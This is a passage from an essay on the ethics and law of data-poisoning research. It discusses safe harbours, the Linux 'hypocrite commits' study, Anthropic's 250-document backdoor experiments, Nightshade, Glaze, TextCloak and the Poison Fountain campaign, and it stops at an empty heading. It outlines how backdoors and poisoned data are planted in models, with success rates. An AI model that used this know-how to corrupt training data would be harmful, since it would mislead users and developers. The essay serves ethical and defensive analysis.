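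A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws. Microsoft pays between $250 and $30,000 for qualifying flaws in its AI services, and its severity ratings for AI flaws include data poisoning. Google (2023) also accepted reports about manipulated training data, but only if the model's output could change a victim's account or data. Google later started a separate AI bounty programme, which excludes problems with content, according to SecurityWeek. A planted lie about a surgeon would probably not qualify, but poisoned data that made an agent delete a user's files might.

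These lists describe the flaws a company wants to know about, but they don't permit researchers to harm its customers while looking for them. For example, a researcher could submit enough ratings to show that a feedback system doesn't limit the number from one account, but too few to change the model. A bounty would normally cover that test, but not an attempt to poison the next version of the chatbot.

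### Safe harbours for AI research

A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief that assesses seven AI developers, reports that companies often block safety research through their terms of service or by suspending researchers who report flaws. Because a legal promise wouldn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* also proposes a "technical" safe harbour that would protect accounts.

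HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, introduced a standard set of promises to AI researchers in January 2026, arguing that legal uncertainty slows responsible testing (HackerOne, 2026). An organisation that adopts the standard promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and to waive conflicting terms of service to a limited extent. It also promises not to sue or report researchers, even if they bypass technical protections. If someone else sues them, the organisation will state that the research was in good faith.

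The promise is fairly secure for researchers who stay within its terms. HackerOne's customer guide, *Safe Harbor*, says organisations shouldn't withdraw protection retroactively or decide on their own whether research was in good faith. New HackerOne programmes include the older safe harbour for ordinary software by default, but customers have to opt in to the AI version.

The AI version would rarely cover poisoning live training data. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* applies only to systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, because the organisation can't authorise research on anyone else's. It also requires researchers to design their tests to avoid any harm to individuals or the public. Its definition of research refers to "accessing or using an AI system", and someone who leaves text on a web page for a crawler may be doing neither. A company could use the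 statement to protect a researcher who poisons a test copy of its model, but it wouldn't bind the newspaper or any other developer.

Other companies' promises have similar limits. IBM (2025) requires researchers to avoid harm to IBM as well as to the public, which would be difficult in a study meant to corrupt one of its models. GitHub, which hosts much of the public code that developers use for training, won't take legal action over good-faith violations of its bounty policy. If a report affects a third party, GitHub may share details that don't identify the researcher, but only after the third party promises not to sue. That could help someone who found a way to alter another person's code, but not against a developer that had already trained on the altered code and refused to make the promise.

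### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the AI safe harbour builds on earlier efforts such as the US Justice Department's policy on security research. In May 2022 the department directed federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy defines good-faith research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid any harm to the public. The researcher must also use the results mainly to make that kind of system, or its users, safer.

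The policy departs from a strict version of the consent argument because it doesn't require the owner's consent, but it still takes owners' interests into account. The department says it enforces the CFAA to protect people's right to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information in their systems. Prosecutors must also consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the Act.

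Someone who poisoned live training data would have trouble relying on the policy. She would be trying to impair a model's integrity, and she would struggle to design the study to avoid harming users she couldn't identify. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), prosecutors should decline a case when the evidence shows that the defendant both intended good-faith research and carried it out, so a sincere wish to improve security is not enough.

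The policy is more useful for the less harmful parts of a study. It lists several acts that aren't enough for federal charges on their own, including using a pseudonym where a social network forbids it and breaking an access rule in a website's terms of service. A researcher who opened a test account to see whether a site checks new users would have a good argument for protection. Her argument would be much weaker if she then used the account to post hundreds of poisoned comments.

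Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* points out that the policy doesn't affect civil claims. It doesn't bind state prosecutors either, and a later administration can change it, as JD Supra notes.

### Proposals for reform in the UK

The UK's Computer Misuse Act has no specific defence for good-faith researchers. The CyberUp Campaign, which has pressed for reform for years, gave Parliament a draft defence for people who can prove that their actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or were in the public interest. The draft covers both section 1, on unauthorised access, and section 3, the offence that best fits poisoning through a public page. It could therefore apply to live poisoning, but the defendant would still have to convince a court that the public interest justified it.

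In February 2026, MPs debated a narrower proposal, a clause about reviewing a defence for researchers that would apply only to section 1, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18*. Any defence that came from the review wouldn't have protected anyone charged under section 3.

The government promised a defence of its own in December 2025, and in the King's Speech the following May it announced plans to amend the Act. People briefed on the details told The Record that the defence would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*). Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a weakness, before confirming it was real. They would also have to be British nationals, hold an accreditation that only about 300 people have, and run the tests personally. The proposals didn't address tests run by AI agents.

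A defence of that kind wouldn't cover poisoning. A researcher could scan a server to show that it is open to strangers, but would have to stop before changing any data on it.

The government repeated its promise in the National Cyber Action Plan, launched on 9 December 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action* (2026) describes the aim as letting cyber security companies test organisations' defences without fear of prosecution. Martin's *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* reports that the plan doesn't specify who would qualify or what safeguards would apply. Even a broader defence might make little difference to a security company hired by a model owner, because the company would already have the owner's permission to test the model.

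## How researchers study poisoning without harming others

Researchers who poison only their own copies of data and models don't need a safe harbour or anybody's permission, but they learn little about how real moderators and filters would respond. They have learned some of this from archived pages, test websites and public records. In the best-known live test, two researchers experimented on strangers without asking them.

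### Training on a private copy

In the 250-document experiments, Souly and colleagues mixed the poison into their own training data, so nobody else's model was at risk. Working privately also let them vary the amount of poison and repeat each run, which made the results more reliable.

A private experiment starts with the poison already in the training set, so it can't show whether a stranger could have put it there. Researchers can partly address this by changing only data that a real attacker could change. Before altering their copy of the LAION-400M image dataset, Carlini and colleagues identified which images were on lapsed domains that someone could buy for $1,000 in total. They replaced only images from that group and left the captions alone, since a buyer couldn't have changed those.

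They also saved money by testing all 20 target pictures in a single model. The success rates reported earlier, 60% and about 90%, are therefore percentages of those targets. One training run can show that the attack can work, but not how much the result would vary by chance.

### Simulating comments in stored pages

Graf and colleagues came closer to real conditions by inserting their comments into stored copies of real web pages. These pages have the menus, clutter and odd layouts that a made-up page would lack, so the test is good evidence of how the programs that extract and filter text behave.

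It is poor evidence of how well spam filters and moderators would block planted comments, because each one replaced a genuine comment that the site had already accepted.

### Testing on a sandboxed site

On their test copy of WordPress, Graf and colleagues tried three automated ways of posting comments, and all three succeeded without logging in.

A sandbox like this shows that the software itself doesn't stop automated comments, but not how many site owners keep the default settings. Researchers could make the test harder by installing popular spam filters, but they would still have to guess how a busy newspaper uses them.

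### Measuring without interfering

To measure how quickly Wikipedia's editors remove vandalism, Carlini and colleagues used public records of past edits. Vandalising articles and timing the response would have been the most accurate method, but they considered it unethical and wanted to avoid making work for volunteers. They searched editors' notes for words such as "revert" and assumed that each reversal undid the edit just before it. When a reversal undid an older edit, this assumption made editors look faster than they were, so the team probably underestimated an attacker's chances of success.

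Their study of lapsed domains involved more contact with strangers. After they bought the domains, their server received about 15 million requests a month, and they took several precautions:

- The server answered every image request with a "not found" error. The team checked that standard download programs would skip the image and carry on, as they would have done if nobody had bought the domain.
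- The home page of each domain explained the study and gave an email address. It offered to return the domain to any owner who had let it lapse by accident, and to delete a downloader's records on request.
- The log held a scrambled version of each visitor's internet address, and the team promised to delete the data when the study ended.
- An instruction file asked ordinary crawlers to stay away.

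The university ethics board, a committee that reviews research involving people, found the study exempt from full review. Nobody wrote to the address on the home page, but that is weak evidence that nobody objected. Download programs request images, not home pages, so most of the people in the log probably never heard of the study. They hadn't consented, but the study posed little risk to them because the team learned only that some computer had requested certain images, which any owner of the domain would have learned too.

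One risk remained after the study. The team planned to let the domains lapse again, which would allow somebody else to buy them.

### Telling the people who can fix it

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets, six datasets began to publish image fingerprints: LAION-400M, three larger LAION lists, CC3M and Conceptual 12M. Two of the other four, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had fingerprints, although most download programs did not check them. That left only VGG Face, which had none, and COYO-700M, which had a looser kind that an attacker can fool.

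The team also stored backup fingerprints for the datasets where it had all or nearly all of the original images. Disclosure worked well here because each dataset had an identifiable maintainer and a remedy already existed. Comment sections have thousands of separate owners, so researchers have no comparable maintainer to notify about planted comments.

### Live tests with consent

Unlike the studies by Carlini and colleagues and by Graf and colleagues, the hot-dog hoax was a live test, run on chatbots that search the web. According to the account Schneier quotes, Thomas Germain got permission from the real journalists he named on his page. He didn't ask the chatbots' owners or users, but a false ranking of hot-dog eaters was unlikely to hurt them.

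Asking moderators for consent can spoil a test, because they will then look harder for planted comments. Companies often deal with this by having a manager approve a test that other staff don't know about, such as a fake phishing email. A reader commenting on the news site LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) pointed out that employees have usually accepted such monitoring as a condition of their work. Volunteers who moderate a forum or edit an encyclopedia have made no such agreement.

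The safest compromise for studying data poisoning is to test each stage separately, with the agreement of whoever controls it. A newspaper could allow planted comments in a section closed to readers and crawlers, and an AI company could train a private test model on poisoned pages. Neither test would put users at risk. The results would be less realistic than those of a single end-to-end test, because no planted comment would have to get past both the newspaper's moderators and the company's filters.

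### The "hypocrite commits" study

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested the people who review changes to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Anyone can email a proposed change, called a patch, and maintainers decide whether to accept it. This process resembles a public dataset that accepts contributions from strangers, although the test didn't involve training an AI model.

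Wu and Lu (2020) describe their procedure in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. They looked for places in the code where only one condition was missing for a security flaw to exist. They then wrote three small patches that each fixed a minor bug nearby but also supplied the missing condition. If a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers would immediately reveal the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch and send a correct one.

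The researchers sent the patches under false names and didn't tell the maintainers about the experiment. Reports differ on how many they sent. LWN counted five patches from two fake accounts, as quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four, one of them valid. The university's count starts on 9 August, but a timeline in Cook (2021), *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, begins with a patch sent on 4 August. All of these sources are consistent with three deliberately flawed patches.

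Wu and Lu did not ask their university's ethics board for approval beforehand. They consulted the board after Lu posted the paper's abstract on Twitter and people objected, and it decided that the study was not human research. A group of security professionals and academics disagreed in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a letter to the organisers of the conference that had accepted the paper. They argued that the developers had been subjects of the experiment.

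The conference had missed the problem too. According to *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper* (Corbet, 2021), four reviewers rated the paper in the top 5% of submissions, and one briefly raised an ethical concern that the others didn't take up.

### The ban and the withdrawal

The conflict escalated in April 2021, when another Minnesota researcher, Aditya Pakki, sent the kernel developers a faulty patch. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, took it for another experiment. He banned contributions from the whole university, prepared to remove 190 of its earlier patches, and listed 68 more to check by hand (Edge, 2021, *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers*). The computer science department suspended the research on 21 April, in a statement reposted by Openwall (2021).

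Kroah-Hartman was probably wrong about Pakki's patch. The university says that the patch belonged to a separate project and that Pakki sent it in good faith, though it was of poor quality. By 22 April, the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which includes senior kernel developers, had also concluded that the recent patches appeared honest. But the earlier deception gave maintainers good reason to distrust anything from the university, including the work of uninvolved people.

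The board then had to recheck 435 contributions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. A reader commented on LWN that the board's report thanks 85 developers for helping. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of Linux.

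Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper in a letter of 26 April. They wrote that they should have asked the kernel's leaders for approval first and didn't want to benefit from an improperly conducted study. They also didn't want other researchers to copy the method.

### How good was the authors' defence?

In their earlier defence, Wu and Lu stressed that no Linux user was ever in danger, and the board's review supports that claim. Wu and Lu admitted wasting maintainers' time, but said they had limited the waste by keeping each patch under five lines and by fixing three real bugs.

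The researchers also argued that the study was not research on people, because it examined the review process and collected no personal information. This argument is less convincing, since the process consists of people reading emails and deciding whom to trust.

Finally, Wu and Lu argued that users have a right to know about weaknesses, citing their 2013 research on Apple's app review, after which Apple strengthened its system. That is a reason to publish weaknesses, but it doesn't show that a researcher has to deceive volunteers to find them. Wu and Lu had also examined 138 earlier patches that had introduced bugs, and had learned a good deal from them about why reviewers miss such patches, without having to deceive anyone. Three more patches were too few to measure how often reviewers fail. The conference's reviewers praised the paper's explanation of why flaws are hard to catch, but noted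 that the basic threat was already known.

The kernel's developers have since written rules for such studies. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* allow anyone to study public code and messages, but experiments on developers require full disclosure and the agreement of each person involved. Sending a patch counts as interacting with developers, who have consented only to contributions made in good faith. Wu and Lu had concluded only that researchers should get approval from community leaders. The stricter kernel rules effectively prevent surprise tests, even ones that might reveal a serious weakness.

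### The Menlo Report's four principles

*The Menlo Report* (2012) is the standard ethical guide for research of this kind. A working group led by David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally adapted it from the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to medical and behavioural research, for studies of computers and networks. They kept the Belmont Report's three principles and added a fourth, on law and the public interest.

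| Principle | What researchers should do | The Linux study |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Get informed consent, and consider people who are affected without being subjects | Maintainers didn't know they were part of an experiment |
| Beneficence | Weigh the likely harms and benefits, and keep harm low | Users were protected, but maintainers lost time and trust |
| Justice | Share the burdens and benefits fairly | Maintainers did unpaid work for a paper that would benefit its authors |
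| Respect for law and public interest | Check the law, be open about methods and accept responsibility | The authors used false names, though they planned to reveal each flaw |

These principles don't forbid all deception. Under American rules that Dittrich and Kenneally's group describes, an ethics board may waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the study couldn't practicably be done without the waiver. Where appropriate, researchers must also explain the study to the subjects afterwards. Wu and Lu might have argued that reviewers who knew about the test would have behaved differently, but they should have made that argument to the board before sending the patches. They later accepted that they could have consulted the kernel's leaders.

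American rules define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains either data through interaction or identifiable private information. A board reading this narrowly could decide that Wu and Lu had gathered data about a process rather than people. The Menlo group recommends asking more broadly whether the research could harm people, and warns that boards with little technical expertise may wrongly exempt risky studies. The boards at both Minnesota and Carlini's institution issued exemptions, although only one of the studies deceived anybody, so an exemption is weak evidence that a study is ethical.

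The broader question is especially useful for data poisoning. A researcher who posts a false claim about a medicine for crawlers to collect may never contact anyone or record a name, so a board could easily exempt the study. Yet the study puts patients at risk if they later ask a chatbot about the medicine. Unlike a flawed patch in an email, the claim may also be impossible to withdraw by the time anyone notices it.

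The Menlo group allows a platform's owner to consent on its customers' behalf in some cases where asking each of them is impracticable and the risk is minimal. A company might reasonably use this exception to approve a test with a harmless trigger that no customer would type by accident, but it would be a poor justification for letting customers receive false medical advice.

### Whether to publish the results

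Even a study that harms nobody may teach others how to attack. Anthropic, which ran the 250-document experiments with Souly and colleagues, acknowledged this risk and published anyway. It described poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers must choose their poison before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. Developers who know about the danger can therefore look for poison, but they may not bother if they think an attack would need millions of documents.

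Anthropic also argued that the number 250 is of limited use to attackers, whose main difficulty is getting any text into a training set. It suggested that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer. But Souly and colleagues suspected that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn a backdoor, so one long page might not have the same effect as 250 short ones.

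The timing argument is stronger. Developers often have months between collecting a page and releasing a model, which is more time than a company gets when somebody publishes a flaw in software that is already running. But the extra time is of little use if no filter can pick out the poisoned pages. The Menlo group makes the opposing point that attackers may use news of a weakness faster than defenders can fix it.

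The main evidence against Anthropic's view comes from Poison Fountain, a campaign to feed corrupted text to AI crawlers. An anonymous organiser said Anthropic's work had inspired the campaign, according to The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*. Futurism reports that the same organiser said the campaign's members work for major American AI companies. If so, they already had access to plenty of technical knowledge, and the paper may have given them more encouragement than instruction.

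They may also have misunderstood it. The Register describes the paper as showing that a few malicious documents can degrade a model's quality. But the 250 documents only planted a backdoor, and that few documents would probably do little to a model's general quality.

One anonymous account isn't enough to show that the campaign wouldn't have started without the paper, and the campaign may not have harmed any model. But Anthropic mainly considered whether its results would make attacks easier, and gave less attention to whether a small, memorable number would make more people want to try.

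Separate papers can also be more useful to an attacker together than apart. Anthropic thought its result was safe to publish partly because it is difficult to get text into a training set. Nine months later, Graf and colleagues published an estimate of how often comments would get through, used the figure of 250 to calculate how many pages an attacker would have to try, and released their code. Their work helps defenders by identifying the filters that remove the most poison and letting developers test their own, but it also weakens that part of Anthropic's reasoning.

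Secrecy would also have drawbacks, because developers can't defend against a weakness they don't know about, and most don't work at the few companies that could afford to repeat the 250-document experiments. Publishing the size of the danger and the possible defences is therefore easier to justify than publishing ready-made poison, which helps attackers far more than it helps anyone checking a dataset.

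## Poisoning one's own works to deter scraping

Some researchers publish poisoning tools for artists to use on their own pictures. Mignon Zakuga, who illustrates book covers and makes art for video games, has seen potential clients turn to AI-generated images that often resembled her own dark, ethereal style. She now runs each new picture through two programs, Nightshade and Glaze, before posting it, according to Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*. Both slightly alter the pixels so that a model trained on the picture learns something false.

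Zakuga's case is the hardest for a rule based on permission. She owns the data but not the model, like the researcher who publishes poisoned comments on her own website. But Zakuga isn't running an experiment, and her poison affects only developers who use her pictures.

Of her two programs, Glaze is meant to make the pictures useless for learning her style, while Nightshade, from the same team, is meant to damage the model of a developer who takes them.

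### Hiding a style

Someone can imitate an artist's style by fine-tuning an open image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, on only 10 to 20 of her pictures and then asking it for new ones. In 2022, artists worried about AI began emailing Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng, computer scientists at the University of Chicago, whose team built Glaze in response.

An image generator turns each picture into a compact set of numbers that represents its features. Glaze finds small pixel changes that are hard for a person to see but move those numbers towards another style. *Glaze* (2023) explains that a model trained on the altered pictures learns the wrong style. For example, it might treat a cartoonist's bubbly drawings as cubist. This affects only the copyist's own version of the model, not other people's copies of Stable Diffusion.

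In the original tests of Glaze, imitations succeeded in 6% of cases when the copyist had altered pictures, compared with 96% for ordinary ones. Hönig, Rando and colleagues found much weaker protection in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). They fine-tuned models on 18 pictures by each of ten artists, then asked people to choose between imitations based on protected and unprotected art. People would never prefer the imitation based on protected art if Glaze worked perfectly, and would prefer it half the time if Glaze did nothing.

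People preferred imitations trained on Glaze-protected pictures to imitations trained on unprotected ones about 30% of the time, although the researchers had used a standard fine-tuning program and had not tried to get around Glaze. Glaze's original results implied at most 10%. When the researchers first cleaned the pictures with widely available image software, the median rose to 40%. Cleaning worked about as well against two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth.

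The judges were paid online workers, because most of the artists the team approached were reluctant to join a study that exposed the tools' weaknesses. Artists might have noticed more flaws in the imitations. But an artist loses the commission if the client can't see the difference, so the workers' opinions are still relevant.

The Chicago team responded with Glaze 2.1, designed to resist these cleaning methods. *GLEAN* (2024) then reported promising results from a program trained to remove the changes Glaze 2.1 makes to pictures. Hönig and colleagues argue that artists will always be at a disadvantage because they have to act first. Once someone has downloaded a picture, the artist can't improve its protection, but the copyist can wait for a better cleaning tool. This argument matters more than any single test because it applies to every future version. Glaze may still deter some casual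 copyists, though the 30% result suggests that others would get past it without trying to.

### Damaging the model

Nightshade targets companies that train image generators for the public. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) observed in *Nightshade* that more than 92% of the nouns they checked in LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million captioned images, each appear in the captions of fewer than 0.04% of the images. Someone who wants to corrupt one word therefore only has to outweigh the images for that word and closely related words.

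The crude way to poison an image generator is to post pictures of cats labelled "dog". In tests, this took 500 to 1,000 pictures, and a filter that compares pictures with captions easily caught them. Nightshade hides the mismatch by altering a real picture of a dog so that the model processes it as a cat while people still see a dog. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL drew the wrong thing about 85% of the time after training on 100 such images, and 96% of the time after training on 200.

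The damage spread to related words. Poisoning "dog" also spoiled pictures of puppies and huskies, and poisoning "fantasy art" affected paintings in the style of the fantasy artist Michael Whelan. When the team poisoned 250 words with 100 images each, the model drew even unrelated subjects badly, and its pictures matched their prompts less well than a 2017 image generator's did.

These results come from updating an already trained model with new data. Developers often do this, so the test is realistic, but an update probably contains far fewer clean pictures of dogs than the original training set did. About 0.1% of the images in LAION-Aesthetic, or roughly 600,000, are associated with the word "dog", and the team didn't test whether 100 poisoned images could outweigh that many. It did poison a model trained from scratch, but on a much smaller dataset.

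Shan and colleagues also tested several defences. A filter that scored how well captions matched pictures found 47% of the Nightshade images and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) did far better with *LightShed*. Because anyone can download Nightshade, they could make their own poisoned images and train a detector on them. The detector identified 99.98% of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones, and LightShed could then remove the changes. The method also works on Glaze.

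Removing the poison is worse for artists than only detecting it. Shan and colleagues pointed out that a developer who detects a Nightshade image will probably leave it out of training, which is all many artists want. With LightShed, the developer can remove the poison and train on the image.

People have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times in total, according to the LightShed project's website. That is good evidence that many artists are worried, but it doesn't show that the tools affect commercial image generators. Nobody appears to have shown that Nightshade has damaged one.

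### Text that is useless for fine-tuning

"Unlearnable examples" are data that people can use normally but from which a model learns little of value. The classic method gives the protected data an easily learned pattern that predicts the right answers. The model learns this pattern instead of the subject, so it does badly on new questions that lack the pattern.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TextCloak*, adapted the idea to the fine-tuning of language models. Their system uses one model to rewrite the questions in a question-and-answer dataset, trains a test model on the result, and tests it on new questions. The rewriting model earns more reward the worse the test model does, but loses reward if the meaning changes or the wording becomes unnatural. Human and AI judges rated the rewritten text almost as useful as the original. The table gives the scores, in per cent, of one 8-billion-parameter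 model.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary text | After protected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 78.7 | 91.9 | 37.7 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 20.7 | 38.5 | 34.5 |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 36.3 | 49.1 | 39.9 |
| Reading comprehension (RACE) | 76.6 | 89.3 | 83.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 74.0 | 80.2 | 72.9 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 63.6 | 67.3 | 41.2 |
| Average | 58.3 | 69.4 | 51.7 |

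Training on protected text lowered the model's average score by 17.7 points compared with training on ordinary text, while earlier methods lowered it by less than three. The protection varied by subject. In mathematics, the unauthorised trainer still got most of the benefit of the text, but in science and medicine, the model ended up far worse than if it had never been trained on the text.

The line between making a work useless and damaging a model is less clear than the contrast between Glaze and Nightshade suggests. Training on a merely useless text would leave a model's score unchanged. Zhao and colleagues distinguish TextCloak from poisoning attacks by purpose, because attackers are malicious while data owners are protecting themselves, but that distinction would make no difference to a patient who got a wrong answer from the medical model.

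Even when the protected text made up only a fifth of the training examples and the rest was clean, the science score fell from 91.2% to 40.8%. A company that had paid for the clean four-fifths of its data would see almost as large a drop as one that had paid for none.

TextCloak kept much of its effect when the researchers paraphrased the protected text or used adversarial training, which makes models less sensitive to small changes. Adversarial training weakened it the most. TextCloak's developers ran these tests themselves, and Glaze also did well in its developers' tests. The tests covered only fine-tuning on question-and-answer datasets, so a novelist who wants to keep a book out of pretraining can't conclude much from them.

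### Poison Fountain and the forum campaigns

Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, gives website owners hidden links to put in their pages, which lead crawlers to a supply of computer code containing logic errors and other bugs. The project isn't designed to protect anybody's work. Its website, quoted by Futurism, calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." One organiser called the project a weapon and argued that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread worldwide.

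There is no public evidence that Poison Fountain has changed any model. When it launched, nobody knew how many sites would join or whether AI companies could easily filter out the code.

The Reddit forum r/poisonai began the same month and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members write absurd news stories for AI systems to pick up. In June, the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo included the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. In the forum's version, Vice President JD Vance had infected him with a bite.

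DuckDuckGo's false summary almost certainly drew on live search results, as the chatbots did in the hot-dog hoax. AdNews describes the language model as absorbing the story, but training is very unlikely because Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, reported the error on 25 June, less than three weeks after the supposed death. He also notes that DuckDuckGo relies on other companies' models, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The false answer has since disappeared.

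### The right to publish an altered picture

An artist doesn't need anyone's permission to alter her own pictures and publish them. She has no contract with the AI company, and if she were charged under American law with damaging its computers, it is arguable whether posting a picture on her own page would meet the charge's transmission element. She also doesn't have to prove that the copying is illegal. Copyright doesn't protect a style, so someone who copies hers may be acting lawfully, but that doesn't entitle them to pictures that are easy to learn from.

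An artist has a stronger grievance if the developer ignored her refusal to have her work scraped. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt, but Shan and colleagues note that developers don't have to comply and that outsiders have no reliable way to catch those who don't. Some companies offer opt-out forms. According to *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI*, a law student's article from Fordham IPLJ, OpenAI's form covered only future datasets, so a picture already in a training set would probably stay there.

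American courts haven't fully settled whether the copying itself is lawful. Fordham IPLJ describes how judges dismissed lawsuits against OpenAI and Google over scraping. The judge in the OpenAI case couldn't assess the claims because the complaint contained so many distracting allegations, and the dismissal didn't decide whether scraping is legal. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge ruled that training language models on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In the European Union, copyright owners can opt out of commercial data mining in a machine-readable form, and a developer that ignores the opt-out may infringe copyright.

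An artist who wins a copyright case can get money or a court order to stop the copying. No court appears to have ruled that the right to refuse copying includes a right to sabotage the copier's model.

### Why an artist could still be liable

Intent is usually the hardest element to prove against people who publish on their own sites, but some of these tools come with a written statement of purpose. Shan and colleagues explain that Nightshade "seeks to corrupt the base model" for all its users. An artist who chose it knowing this couldn't easily call the damage an accident. She could reply that she hoped developers would leave her pictures alone and never train a model on them. Someone who joined Poison Fountain after reading its statement would find that harder to argue.

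A court might also distinguish between Glaze and Nightshade. A model trained on Glazed pictures fails to learn a new style, so it is hard to say what it has lost. Nightshade can make an existing model lose the ability to draw dogs, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning of damage.

Altered pictures reach other people as easily as they reach AI companies, and some of those people may have every right to copy them. If people have lawful access to a work, UK law lets them copy it for data analysis in non-commercial research, even if a contract forbids it. EU law gives research organisations, libraries and museums a similar right that copyright owners can't opt out of. A Techdirt article gives other examples of useful crawling, such as journalists investigating discrimination and the Internet Archive preserving old web pages.

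### Self-defence

Fordham IPLJ describes Glaze as a sort of self-defence and Nightshade as a good offence. This difference matters because people normally accept self-defence only when it is necessary, proportionate and directed at the attacker. Glaze affects the person imitating the artist, whereas Nightshade, if it works, also affects every other user of the image generator, including those who have never tried to copy anyone.

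Whether poisoning is necessary depends on the alternatives. heise's *Like peeing in the sea* describes Anubis, a program that makes each visitor's browser solve a small computing problem. A single reader barely notices the extra work, but it adds up for someone running thousands of bots. Anubis's developer, Xe Iaso, recommends it instead of poisoning. Artists can also put their work behind a login page, but they lose some of their audience. Large scraping operations sometimes get past blocking tools.

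Sullivan's conference talk *Fighting Fire with Venom* (2025) makes the best case for going further than blocking. Blocking doesn't make crawling less worthwhile, so crawler operators have little reason to stop. Venom, Sullivan's experimental toolkit, identifies crawlers and gives them altered content, so that collecting pages at scale becomes a net loss. Ben Zhao similarly hopes that Nightshade will make unlicensed pictures so expensive to clean that companies will pay artists for licences instead. This reasoning is sound if cleaning is expensive. LightShed suggests it may be cheap, in which case the artist puts other people at risk and gains little.

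Proportionality depends largely on what the model gets wrong. A picture of a cow instead of a car is an annoyance, but faulty code of the kind Poison Fountain supplies could end up in software that people rely on, and fine-tuning on protected medical questions made a model's medical answers worse. A poisoner on the open web can't choose which systems collect the poison, and TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that specialised systems in hospitals and banks may be more exposed than the big chatbots, because they often train on narrower data with fewer checks.

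Self-defence justifies Glaze fairly easily. It might justify Nightshade against a developer that ignores opt-outs, as long as the errors it causes stay trivial. It doesn't justify Poison Fountain, because a website owner can join without having any work to protect.

### Civil disobedience

Tanner and colleagues, three Monash University researchers, offer a broader defence in an essay for The Conversation, republished by Stuff (2026). They place data poisoning in a tradition of protest that includes Rosa Parks and the Alabama bus boycott, hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls, and farm workers who broke machinery. They argue that poisoning may be ethical even where it is illegal if governments allow AI companies to violate people's privacy, copyright or right to secure work. They quote the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional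 system".

Most poisoning also fails to meet Rawls's conditions for civil disobedience. *A Theory of Justice* describes it as a public act that appeals to the majority's sense of justice, by people who are willing to accept the legal consequences. Parks kept her seat in full view of the driver and the other passengers, and the police arrested her. Someone who hides faulty code where only crawlers will find it is trying to avoid notice, because a developer who knows about the code can remove it. The salt in the sugar bowls is a closer comparison, but that was sabotage, and it affected the hotel's guests.

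The artist's legal defence also conflicts with the defence that she is engaging in civil disobedience, which is by definition illegal. If she has a legal right to alter her pictures, she may still be protesting, but she doesn't need Rawls's justification for breaking the law.

Tanner and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist, because people trust AI systems too much. In *AI poisoning*, a reply to their essay, Wilkowski (2026) doubts that these methods achieve enough to count as resistance, since each artist has to know about the tools and apply them alone, and companies can adapt. He argues that an effective attack would have to make AI useless for at least some of its most critical purposes.

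If the campaigners' poison is weak, it puts no pressure on AI companies, and if it is strong enough to ruin a critical system, the people who depend on that system suffer first. Glaze largely avoids this problem because its aim is smaller. It fits what Agnew, McKee and colleagues (2023) call "technologies of resistance", which are meant to restore control to people whose data others collect.

### Whether a warning helps

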